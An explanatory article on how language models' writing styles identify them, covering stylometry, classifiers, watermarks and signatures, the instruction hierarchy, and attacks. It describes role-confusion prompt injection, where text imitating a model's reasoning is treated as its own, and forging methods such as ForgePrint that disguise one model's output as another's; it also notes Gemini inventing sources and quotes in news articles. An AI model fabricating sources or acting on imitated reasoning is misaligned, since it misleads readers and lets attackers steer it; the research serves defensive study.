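# A language model's recognizable writing style: security weakness or proof of origin

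## What a house style is and who relies on it

A large language model is a computer program that writes text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each run on one. Companies train these models on very large bodies of writing, which overlap considerably between companies, and then train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Even so, each model has its own habits of wording, syntax, formatting and content, which recur without anyone asking for them. These habits make up its house style.

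Suppose someone asks two models why bread goes stale. One might answer:

> Great question! Bread goes stale for two reasons:
>
> - **Starch:** it slowly hardens into crystals.
> - **Moisture:** it moves from the crumb to the crust.
>
> Overall, freezing the loaf is the best way to slow this down.

The other might answer:

Bread goes stale because its starch slowly hardens into crystals and moisture moves from the crumb to the crust. Freezing the loaf is the best way to slow this down.

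Both answers give the same facts in the same order. The bulleted answer opens with a compliment, puts its labels in bold and closes with "Overall". The plain one starts with the bread and introduces its second reason with a spaced dash. One answer is weak evidence of which model wrote it, but after reading a hundred from each, most people could tell the two models apart without seeing their names.

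Real house styles are of this kind. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave strong models unlabelled stories, news articles and opinion pieces and asked which company's model had written each one, and why. The clues for OpenAI's GPT models were hedged claims, aphorisms and news copy without the serial comma. For Anthropic's Claude, they were dry wit, quiet endings and spaces around dashes, and for Google's Gemini, stacked adjectives, stock clichés and a mix of curly and straight quotation marks. Some habits concerned content more than wording. Gemini's news articles contained invented sources and quotes, while GPT's included comments on gaps in the evidence.

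These descriptions go out of date quickly. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied models from 2024 and found that ChatGPT often used "certainly" and "overall" and put key points in bold, while Claude tended to use "according to" and simple lists. Little of that resembles the later description by Desai and colleagues. Part of the difference must come from the material, since Sun and colleagues mostly looked at chat answers and Desai and colleagues at fiction and journalism. A description of how Claude writes therefore needs to specify the model version and the kind of task.

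### Where the habits come from

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual loop. The model takes all the tokens so far, including the user's question, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities form the next-token distribution, p(next token | tokens so far). The software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws an end token or the text reaches a length limit.

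A model's style is made up of many preferences, such as how often it opens with a compliment. For the bread question, one model might give "Great" a probability of 0.30 as the opening word, and another might give it 0.01. Each word is drawn at random, but the probabilities come from the model's trained parameters, which stay the same between conversations. Over thousands of similar questions, the first model would therefore open with the compliment about 30% of the time and the second about 1%.

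The method of drawing tokens from a model's probability distribution has little effect on its style, which evidently comes from the distribution itself. Sun and colleagues generated answers from one small Llama model under four different drawing rules, including one that always takes the most probable token. They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to tell which rule had produced each answer. On the pair of rules it distinguished best, it was right 59.6% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

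A prompt can change a model's style much more, because the model conditions on the request when it predicts every later token. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) stresses how flexible the models are in register, genre and voice. A model that talks like a pirate on request still has its house style and returns to it once the requests stop.

A model's natural fingerprint is the part of its house style that nobody planted on purpose and that lets a classifier identify the model. *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026) uses a similar term, "implicit fingerprints", for stable patterns that make an output traceable to its model. Much of the fingerprint lies in word choice. Sun and colleagues' classifier did nearly as well when they shuffled the words in the answers, but far worse when they shuffled the letters. People first used stylometry, the measurement of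 writing habits to identify an author, on human authors, and it transfers imperfectly to models. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* points out that model output is standardized, which helps a classifier, but often lacks the personal irregularities that experts use to tell human authors apart.

A model's stylistic fingerprint can also spread through distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. The new model can pick up the existing model's writing habits along with its skills.

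### Recognizing a voice, checking a signature

Attribution means inferring from a text which model or person probably wrote it. It can work well, but a good imitation can defeat it. Authentication means establishing the source by a check that an imitator without the required secret or access cannot pass. One such check is a digital signature, which is much harder to fake than a handwritten one. The signer runs the text and a private key through an algorithm, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the result. *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, the United States federal standard by Chen, Moody and colleagues, gives the purposes of a signature as detecting unauthorized changes and confirming who signed.

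Attribution comes with a chance of error, and the error that hurts people most is the false accusation. For a detector of AI text, its frequency is

false positive rate = (human texts flagged as AI) / (all human texts tested)

Desai and colleagues ran Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model, on 9,687 English texts that they could trust to be human. It flagged one, a rate of about 0.01%, while catching 97% of the texts that were fully AI-written. Whether a flag should convince anyone depends on both figures together, and the likelihood ratio combines them:

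likelihood ratio = P(evidence | claim is true) / P(evidence | claim is false)

Here the evidence is the flag and the claim is that an AI wrote the text, so the ratio is 0.97 divided by 1/9,687, or about 9,400. Multiplying this ratio by the odds before the test gives the odds after it. If one text in a hundred is AI-written, the odds start at 1 to 99, and a flag raises them to about 95 to 1.

That figure is less reliable than it looks because it rests on a single error. The same model flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that a commercial detector had labelled human. Desai and colleagues note that some of those articles may have been AI-written. If they were all human, the ratio drops to about 190, and the odds that a flag on the same pile is correct are only about 2 to 1.

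The same arithmetic explains how small preferences add up to a fingerprint. Take a hundred places in a text where either of two wordings would do. Model A picks the longer wording 60% of the time, and model B picks it 40% of the time. A text with sixty long choices and forty short ones is then 1.5 to the power of 20, or about 3,300 times, more probable from A than from B. (This treats the choices as independent, which real word choices are not.)

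The human texts in a test set come from people who were not trying to sound like a machine, let alone a particular one. If the alternative to "Claude wrote this" is "someone carefully copied Claude's style", the telltale habits are about equally probable either way, so the likelihood ratio falls towards 1 and the style is almost no evidence of the source. A low false positive rate on ordinary writing therefore offers no protection against deliberate imitation, which authentication is designed to detect.

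### Forging and removal

Forging, also called spoofing, means making a text that people or software wrongly attribute to a particular source. Removal, also called scrubbing or evasion, means changing a text so that its true source no longer shows. Forging and removal hurt different people. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) gives the example of a forger who makes fraudulent or antisemitic text look like the output of a company's model, so that the company takes the blame. Removal helps plagiarists pass off a model's work as their own.

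A mark can be hard to remove but easy to forge, or the reverse. A watermark is a statistical pattern that the provider plants in a model's word choices with a secret key and later detects with that key. It has to survive editing to resist removal, but *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (Pang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) argues that this lets anyone change a date or a drug dose in a watermarked text and present the falsified version with the watermark still in place. Nobody can forge a digital signature without the private key, but a single edit invalidates it, so a plagiarist can get rid of it by changing a comma.

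Checking whether a text came from a model and checking whether it is still exactly what the model wrote place conflicting demands on a watermark. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes embedding two in the same text, a robust one to show the origin and a fragile one that breaks when someone edits the wording.

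A natural fingerprint looks more like the sturdy pattern, but no key protects it. This is a large disadvantage because an imitator can study the fingerprint using only the model's ordinary output.

### Who reads the style

People and classifiers outside the model have only the text to go on. This is true of a teacher reading an essay and of a company that suspects a rival of distilling its model. The method is attractive mainly because it doesn't need the cooperation of the model's provider, but it depends on natural differences between writers. Dathathri and colleagues warned in 2024 that those differences may shrink as models improve. However, the best models of 2026 are far better at spotting AI text than those of 2024.

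A watermark detector uses a secret key to recompute which tokens the watermark would have favoured, then measures how often the text uses them. It does not need access to the model, and its score does not depend on whether the prose sounds machine-written. Someone without the key can copy all of a model's mannerisms and still usually fail to reproduce the pattern.

The model also reads its own input. Sometimes its task is self-recognition, which means distinguishing text it generated from text that others wrote. More often, it has to work out in the middle of a job which parts of the preceding text are instructions, which are information and which are its own earlier work. There may be no person watching when it does this, and it can act directly on a mistake.

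### Roles and the model's own reasoning

A chat window shows separate messages, but *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that the model receives one continuous string. This string contains the provider's instructions, the user's question, any fetched web pages and everything the model has written so far. Software inserts labels that divide it into parts called roles, each showing who is speaking. The practice began as a trick around 2020, when people typed words such as "User" and "Assistant" into their prompts to get a text predictor to answer a question instead of continuing it. With ChatGPT in 2022, these words became special markers that the provider's software adds and that users cannot normally type.

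OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, lists five message roles. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, and user messages from the person using it. Assistant messages are the model's output, and tool messages contain the output of programs, such as search results or a fetched page.

Roles also have ranks. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), a set of exercises for training models to respect those ranks, puts system above developer, developer above user, and user above tool. If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, the model should refuse. The general rule starts with every possible reply and goes down the ranks, keeping only the replies that each role's instructions allow and ignoring any role's instructions that would leave no reply. If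 the system message requires French, the developer wants at most fifty words and the user demands English, the model should give a short answer in French, because the user's demand would rule out every reply the first two allow.

Assistant and tool messages have no authority of their own in OpenAI's scheme, so a model need not obey a command it reads on a web page. The assistant label also does not prove that the model wrote a message, since OpenAI lets developers submit "assistant" messages that the model never generated.

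Reasoning text fits awkwardly into this ranking. Many current models write out their working, called chain of thought, before they answer, and this working has its own label. It is not supposed to outrank anyone's instructions, but the model has to rely on it because, as Ye and colleagues point out, the working would be pointless if the model had to derive it again before using it. So the model tends to build on its earlier conclusions without scrutinizing them as it would a claim from an unfamiliar source.

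That reliance is safe as long as the model identifies its reasoning by the label, which an outsider cannot normally write. But reasoning also has a recognizable style, which an outsider can imitate. Ye and colleagues compare the danger to judging a stranger's profession by talk and dress instead of asking for identification. They call the resulting error role confusion, meaning that the model treats text as coming from the role it resembles, regardless of its label. They found that imitated reasoning can cause this error.

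A teacher checking an essay and a model sorting through its own input may therefore both rely on writing habits that anyone can study and copy. When does a recognizable style help a defender trace where a text came from, and when does it help an imitator?

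## How well a text gives away the model that wrote it

Before asking how an imitator might abuse a model's style, it helps to know how often style identifies the right writer when nobody is imitating someone else. The methods researchers developed for human authors are the easiest to follow because they mostly consist of counting words.

### The Federalist Papers

Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published the Federalist Papers anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New York to ratify the United States Constitution. Hamilton and Madison later claimed to have written the same twelve essays. They also wrote very similarly. In *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, Mosteller and Wallace (1963) give average sentence lengths of 34.55 words for Hamilton and 34.59 for Madison.

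Mosteller and Wallace looked for words that have little to do with the subject. "War" is common in an essay about armies and rare in one about voting, whoever wrote them. Function words such as "by", "to" and "upon" appear at steadier rates across subjects. The best single word was "upon", which Hamilton used about three times in a thousand words and Madison about once in six thousand.

Suppose a disputed essay of 2,000 words does not contain "upon" at all. At his usual rate Hamilton would have used it six times, and Madison a third of a time. If the word turns up at random at a steady rate (a Poisson distribution), the probability of not seeing it is e raised to minus the expected count:

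P(no "upon" | Hamilton) = e^(−6) ≈ 0.0025

P(no "upon" | Madison) = e^(−0.33) ≈ 0.72

The absence of one word gives a likelihood ratio of about 290 in Madison's favour. Mosteller and Wallace combined such evidence from thirty words. They put more trust in a distribution that lets a writer's rate of using a word vary from essay to essay than in one that assumes a steady rate, because the steady-rate assumption exaggerates the odds. For one of Hamilton's essays, the choice between the two distributions changed the odds by a factor of about 22,000.

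The analysis attributed all twelve disputed essays to Madison. The weakest case was No. 55, with odds of 80 to 1 in his favor after the two statisticians had reduced them to correct for known exaggerations. They were surprised that the most common function words contributed more to the attribution than rare words that only one of the two candidates used.

These odds compare two possibilities, that Hamilton wrote an essay or that Madison did. Mosteller and Wallace acknowledged that their calculation did not cover a Hamilton draft heavily revised by Madison, though they thought this unlikely. In a tutorial on stylometry, Laramée (2018) notes that some later research suggests the two men wrote more of the essays together than anyone had suspected.

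### Burrows's Delta

In the early 2000s the literary scholar John Burrows introduced Delta, a measure that handles any number of candidates. According to *Testing Burrows's 'Delta'*, Burrows demonstrated it on verse by twenty-five poets of the English Restoration, using the 150 most frequent words. It first converts each word's rate into a z-score, which expresses how far a text is from the average of the whole collection, in standard deviations:

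z_i(D) = (f_i(D) − μ_i) / σ_i

Here f_i(D) is the relative frequency of word i in text D, and μ_i and σ_i are the mean and standard deviation of that frequency across the collection. Delta is the average gap between the z-scores of two texts over n words:

Δ(D, D′) = (1/n) × Σ |z_i(D) − z_i(D′)|

The investigator computes Delta between the disputed text and each candidate's known writing, and picks the candidate with the smallest value. *Towards a better understanding of Burrows's Delta in literary authorship attribution* (Evert, Proisl and colleagues, 2015) leaves out the division by n, which does not affect the ranking of candidates.

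Here is an invented example with three words and two candidates. The rates are per thousand words, with z-scores in brackets.

| Word | Mean | Standard deviation | Disputed text | Author A | Author B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 10 | 70 (1.0) | 65 (0.5) | 50 (−1.0) |
| to | 30 | 4 | 26 (−1.0) | 28 (−0.5) | 34 (1.0) |
| upon | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 (−1.0) | 1.25 (0.5) | 0.75 (−0.5) |

Δ(text, A) = (0.5 + 0.5 + 1.5) / 3 ≈ 0.83

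Δ(text, B) = (2.0 + 2.0 + 0.5) / 3 = 1.5

Author A is closer, even though "upon" alone would suggest B. Without z-scores, "upon" would hardly affect the result. The two authors' raw rates differ by 15 for "the" and by only 0.5 for "upon", so the result would depend almost entirely on "the". Evert and colleagues confirmed this on novels by twenty-five German authors. When they used raw rates, words below the hundred most common made hardly any difference, and the novels no longer grouped well by author.

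Delta has limits that come up again with language models. Burrows, in *Textual Analysis*, reports that attribution by common words gets less reliable as poems get shorter, although it stays far better than chance. Genre also interferes, and in the same study a comic travel poem by Charles Cotton landed far from most of the other poems because it told a story in colloquial language. Stein and Argamon, in *A Mathematical Explanation of Burrows's Delta*, conclude that the method suits only documents of the same well-defined type.

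Some candidate always has the smallest Delta, so if the disputed text in the example was written by a third person who was not among the candidates, the calculation still returns A. Stein and Argamon count this as a separate kind of error from picking the wrong author when the right one was among the candidates.

### Letting a neural network choose the features

A fine-tuned text classifier does the same job as Delta, but nobody has to choose the words. It starts from a language model that has already learned from a great deal of text and that can turn a passage into an embedding, a list of numbers reflecting its wording and meaning. A final layer converts the embedding into a score for each candidate, s_1 to s_N, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

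P(candidate k | text) = exp(s_k) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_N))

Fine-tuning runs the classifier on labelled texts and adjusts its parameters slightly each time to raise the probability of the correct candidate. Any feature that separates the candidates in the training texts, from function words to bullet points, can affect the scores.

Sun and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell apart five chat models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They gave all five the same prompts from UltraChat, a varied collection of dialogues and instructions, and gathered 11,000 answers from each. They trained the classifier on 10,000 answers per model and tested it on the remaining 1,000. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. When it had to choose between only two models, its accuracy ranged from 97.2% to 99.9%.

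Much simpler tools came close. An embedding model from 2018 reached 90.8% on the same five models. A linear classifier that used only weighted counts of single words and word pairs, a method similar to Mosteller and Wallace's, reached 85.5%.

The classifier also needed little text. It was right about half the time from the first token of an answer alone. Chat models tend to open in set ways, and ChatGPT, for example, often starts with "certainly". One token from the middle of a novel would presumably help much less. Accuracy rose as the classifier read more of each answer and levelled off after about 256 tokens, or a couple of hundred words.

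### Where in the text the fingerprint sits

To find out what the classifier was using, Sun and colleagues altered the answers in various ways and trained a new classifier on each altered version. These are the results for the five chat models:

| Version of the answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% |
| Punctuation, formatting and other special characters removed | 95.1% |
| The same, with the words shuffled | 88.9% |
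| The same, with the letters shuffled | 39.1% |
| Formatting only, with a placeholder for all other text | 73.1% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarized in one paragraph | 58.1% |

The shuffling results show that much of the fingerprint lies in vocabulary. Even very common words help identify the model: Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other four models. But letter frequencies are nearly the same for every model.

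Formatting alone identifies the model with 73.1% accuracy, yet removing formatting and punctuation from the full text lowers accuracy by only two points. Layout and vocabulary therefore both carry the fingerprint, so deleting one leaves the other. Asking for plain text does not hide a model either. When Sun and colleagues told four small open models to avoid all formatting, accuracy in identifying them fell from 96.3% to 91.4%.

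A Chinese translation contains almost none of the original English words, so the 91.8% accuracy must come from other features, such as which points the model makes and how much detail it gives. Sun and colleagues conclude that meaning matters more than exact word choice, but the table supports only the weaker claim that either is nearly enough without the other. A summary also removes most of the detail, and accuracy then falls to 58.1%. This is still almost three times the chance rate, so the points a model makes help identify it even without most of the detail.

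In one respect, these figures make an investigator's task look easier than it is. Each new classifier was trained on thousands of altered answers, but a plagiarist who paraphrases a text does not give the investigator labelled samples of the result. A classifier trained only on originals could do much worse.

Kikteva, Romazanov and colleagues (2026), in *Show Me How You Reason and I'll Tell You Who You Are*, looked for a signal that holds up better when a text is rewritten. Their software extracts the argument in the finished text, not the model's chain of thought, as a graph, which is roughly a map of which statements support which others. A neural network then uses the graph to predict the text's source. On texts that another program had paraphrased, or translated into another language and back, this method beat a conventional classifier by up to 27 percentage points.

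### New subjects and new languages

Sun and colleagues also tested whether their classifiers had only learned the quirks of one set of prompts. They trained the classifiers on answers to one of four prompt collections and tested them on answers to the other three. Accuracy on four small open models stayed between 88.3% and 99.1%. But all four collections consist of requests to an assistant, so the test prompts were still fairly similar to the training prompts.

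Going from news to essays is harder. Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Synergizing Stylometrics with Semantics*, combined a fine-tuned neural network with traditional stylometry. The stylometric half measures sentence length, variety of vocabulary, the shares of nouns and verbs, the depth of the grammar and recurring grammatical patterns. It also uses a second model to rewrite the text and measures how much changes, on the theory that machine prose changes less than human prose. The system had to attribute each text to one of six language models or to a human.

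Lu and colleagues report macro-F1, a common score in this field. For each candidate, precision is the share of texts attributed to that candidate that it really wrote, and recall is the share of its texts that the classifier attributed to it. The two combine as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and macro-F1 is the average over all candidates, with 1 as a perfect score. When the training and test texts were of the same kind, the combined method scored 0.945 on essays, 0.966 on news and 0.956 on a third collection. When Lu and colleagues trained it on news and tested it on essays, it scored 0.708. Two purely neural methods fell to about 0.46. The stylometric measurements helped a good deal, then, but a classifier that looked nearly perfect on news was much less reliable on essays.

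Changing the persona seems to matter less than changing the genre. Lu and colleagues had four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, rewrite news articles in the same strictly defined persona, and their method still scored 0.952. Choosing among four candidates is easier than choosing among the seven in the other tests, but the shared persona clearly did not make the models sound the same.

*Who Wrote the Book?* (Shetty, Xu and colleagues, 2026) moved from articles to whole books. The test set, GhostWriteBench, contains 325 English books by ten models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini Pro and Kimi K2. Each model drafted an outline and then wrote the book piece by piece, using a running summary to keep the story consistent. The books average 49,000 words. Shetty and colleagues cut 1,500 tokens from both ends of each book so that a classifier could not rely on title pages and similar clues.

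With ten to thirty-five training books per model, the four best existing methods scored 0.94 to 0.96 on familiar genres and 0.85 to 0.92 on new ones. With only three to five, they scored 0.40 to 0.53 on familiar genres and 0.20 to 0.27 on new ones, even though they had a whole book to examine.

Greco, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *MultiGhostBench*, extended the experiment to 928 books by five models in six languages. They trained classifiers on one language and tested them on another. Methods based on word counts predictably scored close to zero in most pairings. Multilingual neural classifiers transferred some of what they had learned, least successfully to Chinese. This is better evidence than Sun and colleagues' translation experiment that part of a model's fingerprint does not depend on the language, because here the classifiers had no training examples in the test language.

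### Sibling models and new versions

Models from the same family are harder to tell apart. Sun and colleagues tested a classifier on four sizes of Qwen2.5, a Chinese open model, and it named the right size 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it chose between only two sizes, its accuracy ranged from 63.1% to 85.5%, depending on the pair. Models in a family usually share training data and procedures, so similar writing styles are to be expected.

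Further training evidently affects a model's style more than size does. The same classifier could tell the raw 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from the version trained to follow instructions 96.8% of the time. For two instruction-trained models, one about ten times the size of the other, its accuracy was 83.4%.

*The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) examined 50,000 programs from twenty models and found that even models of the same family or size left distinct signatures in their code.

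In practice, new versions of a model cause trouble for classifiers. One trained on GPT-4.1 will soon have to deal with GPT-5.1, which it has never seen. Shetty and colleagues found that existing methods tend to confuse models of the same family, so a classifier that gets the version wrong may still identify the right company. When they counted "GPT-5.1" as a correct answer for a book by GPT-4.1, the scores of three neural methods went up.

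Kikteva and colleagues report that their argument graphs beat the conventional classifier by 19 points on model versions absent from the training data of both. This is encouraging for the graphs, but it also means the conventional classifier scored at most 81% on those versions.

### Models missing from the list

Sun and colleagues achieved 97.1% accuracy in a test where every text came from one of five models, and the classifier had been trained on text from all five. Outside a laboratory, a text can come from any of hundreds of models or from a person.

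Sun and colleagues ran an experiment that shows what happens then, although they meant it as a way to measure similarity between models. They added Microsoft's Phi-4 to the five chat models, left out one of the six, trained a classifier on the rest and gave it the missing model's answers. With Grok missing, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. With DeepSeek missing, it attributed 76.0% of DeepSeek's answers to Phi-4. The errors pile up on one innocent candidate. (Distillation is one possible reason for such a resemblance.)

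Suppose the classifier is given 1,000 texts, with 100 from each of five known models, including ChatGPT, and 500 from models outside the list. It labels 97% of the known models' texts correctly but necessarily gets all the others wrong, so its overall accuracy is 48.5%. If it attributes 80% of the outside texts to ChatGPT, about 500 texts are labeled as ChatGPT's, of which ChatGPT wrote 97. An accusation based on that label would be wrong about four times out of five, even with 97% accuracy on the known models.

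A classifier's confidence can be high even when the text hardly resembles the writing of any candidate model. Softmax probabilities add up to 1 over the listed candidates and depend only on the differences between their scores. If two candidates score 12 and 7, the first gets a probability of 99.3%, and it gets the same probability if the text resembles both so little that they score −20 and −25.

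The usual remedy is a threshold below which the classifier declines to name anyone. Shetty and colleagues tested this by leaving each of their ten models out of training in turn. They used one threshold for all texts, since an investigator would not know in advance whether the true author was on the list. For a missing model, the right response was to name nobody. These are the macro-F1 scores with ten or more training books per model:

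| Method | Known models, familiar genres | Model missing from the list |
|---|---|---|
| N-grams (counts of short sequences) | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| Fine-tuned BERT, an early neural language model | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| TopFormer | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| DeTeCtive | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| TRACE | 0.91 | 0.58 |

TRACE is Shetty and colleagues' own method. It runs the book through GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and records the entropy of GPT-2's prediction at each token. Entropy, −Σ p log p over all possible next tokens, measures how uncertain the prediction is. TRACE plots each token's entropy against that of the next token, and for a whole book the plot resembles a contour map. It then looks for the most similar map among books by known models. Like Delta, it yields a distance, so a text can be far from every known model.

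TRACE's advantage is less certain than it looks in the table. Scores for missing models varied between random splits of the data by about 0.20 for TRACE and 0.35 for n-grams. A variant of TRACE that compares the maps differently scored 0.96 on known models but only 0.37 on missing ones. TRACE also needs long texts, and making it work on texts shorter than about 10,000 tokens is still an open problem. The gap between the two columns is much more certain, since every method shows it.

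TRACE rejected human authors more easily. Shetty and colleagues gave it books by ten people whose writing it had not seen, and both entropy variants scored a perfect 1.00, while DeTeCtive scored 0.16. But the books came from Project Gutenberg, which mostly holds older works, so contemporary human prose may be harder to reject.

Collecting more training data does not always help either. Greco and colleagues found that training on more books improved the best scores on known models in every language, but made one of the strongest neural classifiers worse at rejecting unknown models in Italian, Chinese and English. They suggest that the classifier had become overconfident and was attributing unknown models' texts to known ones. N-grams, the weakest method on unknown models in the table above, became the best in five of the six languages. Because the results are so inconsistent, an investigator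 would have to test a method on held-out models similar to those most likely to have written the text before trusting it.

A closed list of candidates is reasonable when other evidence rules out all other possible sources. Mosteller and Wallace could consider only two candidates because historians had already ruled out everyone else. A company might do the same if its records show that an employee had access to only two models. Without such evidence, a match with Claude means that the text is more like Claude's writing than like that of the other candidates tested. Those candidates will never include someone deliberately copying Claude.

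## How one model's fingerprint is forged on another's text

Researchers usually test attribution on writers who are not trying to mislead anyone, but *Adversarial Stylometry* (Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt, 2012) tested it on people trying to deceive. The paper gave its name to the branch of stylometry that covers both hiding one's own style and imitating someone else's.

### Human imitators

Brennan and colleagues recruited 45 writers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each writer submitted at least 6,500 words of existing formal prose, such as school essays and work reports, and then wrote two new passages of about 500 words. In one, they described their neighbourhood while trying to hide their style, with no advice on how. In the other, they described their day in the third person while imitating the novelist Cormac McCarthy, after reading 2,500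 words of *The Road*. McCarthy suited the task because his style is distinctive enough to give amateurs a fair chance of imitating it. The job took about an hour and paid up to five dollars.

Three classifiers then predicted who wrote each text. The simplest was a small neural network that used nine measurements, such as sentence length and the number of different words. Another used the writer's choice of words where many synonyms exist. The most complex used 557 features, including 403 function words.

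When the writers hid their style, the two simpler classifiers did no better than guessing, and the elaborate one did only somewhat better. When they imitated McCarthy and his writing was among the candidates, a classifier attributed the text to him up to 67% of the time. The elaborate classifier made this mistake about half as often as the others. The synonym classifier had been far more accurate than the small neural network on undisguised writing, yet both misattributed the imitations about equally often, so accuracy on undisguised writing is evidently a poor guide to how well a classifier resists forgery.

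Many of the writers told Brennan and colleagues that they had "dumbed down" their prose to hide their identity, and their passages do contain shorter words and sentences. Those imitating McCarthy aimed for grim description and also shortened their sentences, as he often does.

These results exaggerate the effect of disguise, according to *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (2022). The original study compared the disguised passages with the writers' older work, which is easier to classify because people return to the same subjects. The replication added a control group that described their neighbourhood in their normal style. With ten candidates, the classifier named the right person about 40% of the time for the control group and about 20% for those who hid their style or imitated McCarthy, compared with 10% for guessing. Disguise therefore roughly halved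 the accuracy, a much smaller effect than in the original study. The replication had only 17 imitators, and it measured how often the classifier still found the real writer, not how often the imitations passed for McCarthy, so the 67% figure still rests on the original experiment.

### Rewriting without a target

A language model can rewrite text much faster than a person. Sun and colleagues' classifier coped well with paraphrased answers, but it had trained on such answers. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, measured what happens without such training. Seven models wrote about financial risk, another model rewrote the results in four ways, and two classifiers trained only on the originals tried to name the source:

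| Version of the text | Word-count classifier | Neural classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 96.0% |
| Translated into another language and back | 96.7% | 78.7% |
| Paraphrased | 53.1% | 54.7% |
| Rewritten to evade stylometry | 46.9% | 48.9% |
| Rewritten in the style of company filings | 29.0% | 9.4% |

Random guessing would be right 14.3% of the time, so the neural classifier did worse than chance on the company-filing style. It must have tended to attribute the text to particular wrong models.

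Armstrong also tested a classifier that could decline to answer. It listed every source it could not rule out, and the test counted an answer only if the list contained exactly one name. On paraphrased text, the classifier named a single wrong source only 0.3% of the time. On text rewritten in the style of a company filing, this happened 40.8% of the time, and for one of the seven models 85.7% of the time. The rewriting was meant to make the text sound like a human-written filing, but it made one model's work look like another's by accident.

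The rewriting did not make the text look human, however. A separate test still distinguished AI from human writing almost perfectly after every kind of rewriting. That test was fairly easy, since the human texts were extracts from company filings and the AI texts were summaries.

Some parts of a fingerprint are easier to remove than others. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) used classifiers to identify which of eight models had written an answer, testing different kinds of evidence. They cut the first and last words of each answer and removed its formatting, punctuation and capital letters. Accuracy based on layout, length and punctuation fell from 52.4% to 25.6%, while accuracy based on words and letter sequences fell only from 80.1% to 67.8%. With all the evidence combined, accuracy was 81.4% on the original answers. It was 55.9%, still more than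 four times the chance rate, on answers that a model had paraphrased before they were stripped in the same way. Someone who wants to pass off one model's text as another's therefore has to hide the first model's remaining habits as well as add the second's.

### Aiming at a chosen model

In *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could make one model's text pass for that of another specific model. They collected summaries from four small, cheap commercial models: Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4 Fast and GPT-4.1 mini. All four summarized the same news stories, scientific papers, chat conversations and how-to articles, so a classifier could not tell the models apart by subject.

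The attacker trained a classifier on one set of documents and used it to develop the attack. For each kind of document, the defender trained four classifiers of different designs on a separate set, and the attacker never queried any of them. On unaltered summaries, the defender's classifiers identified the right model 85.9% of the time on average.

Yuan and colleagues kept two scores:

evasion rate = (rewrites attributed to any model but the true source) / (all rewrites)

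forging rate = (rewrites attributed to the chosen target) / (all rewrites)

If an attacker rewrites a GPT summary to look like Gemini's and the classifier attributes it to Grok, the attempt counts as evasion but not as forgery.

DIPPER, an existing paraphrasing program that does not aim at a target, evaded attribution 61.3% of the time but hit the chosen target only 20.4% of the time. The second figure is exactly a third of the first because each paraphrase served as the attempt at all three possible targets. The best earlier method that does aim at a target first drafts a plan of the target's style from sample texts. It evaded attribution 75.2% of the time but hit the target only 33.1% of the time.

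Yuan and colleagues' own system, ForgePrint, had an evasion rate of 85.7% and a forging rate of 60.8%. So about seven in ten of the texts that were not attributed to their true source were attributed to the intended target, compared with fewer than half for the earlier method.

ForgePrint works in two stages. First, a fairly large open model proposes several rewrites of each text, guided by differences between the source and target models' summaries, and the attacker's classifier picks the one most like the target's writing. Then a much smaller model trains on these choices until it can produce a convincing rewrite in one attempt. Its last round of training prioritizes factual accuracy over resemblance to the target. In use, the small model receives only the summary and the names of the source and target models.

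In one example, Grok summarized a news story about two teenage footballers who were due to train with Manchester United. ForgePrint turned Grok's two long sentences into four shorter ones with a general opening, and left out the length of the free kick that had made one of the players known. Three of the four classifiers attributed the result to Gemini. A simpler method, which just asked a model for a version in Gemini's style, fooled only one classifier. Its version was full of exclamations and excited adjectives, while Gemini's own summary of the story was plain prose.

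Yuan and colleagues also disguised an open model, Gemma 4, as each of the four commercial ones. After further training on Gemma's summaries, the small model succeeded 68.3% of the time, even though Gemma was one of the sources the classifiers in this test could identify. This test used only news stories.

A reseller who charges for a premium model while running a free one could use such a disguise cheaply. Yuan and colleagues estimate that generating a thousand summaries with Gemma costs 38 cents on a rented processor, and that disguising them adds about one cent on a cheaper processor. A thousand summaries from Claude Opus 5 would cost $8.78 at list price. These estimates exclude the one-time cost of building the attack.

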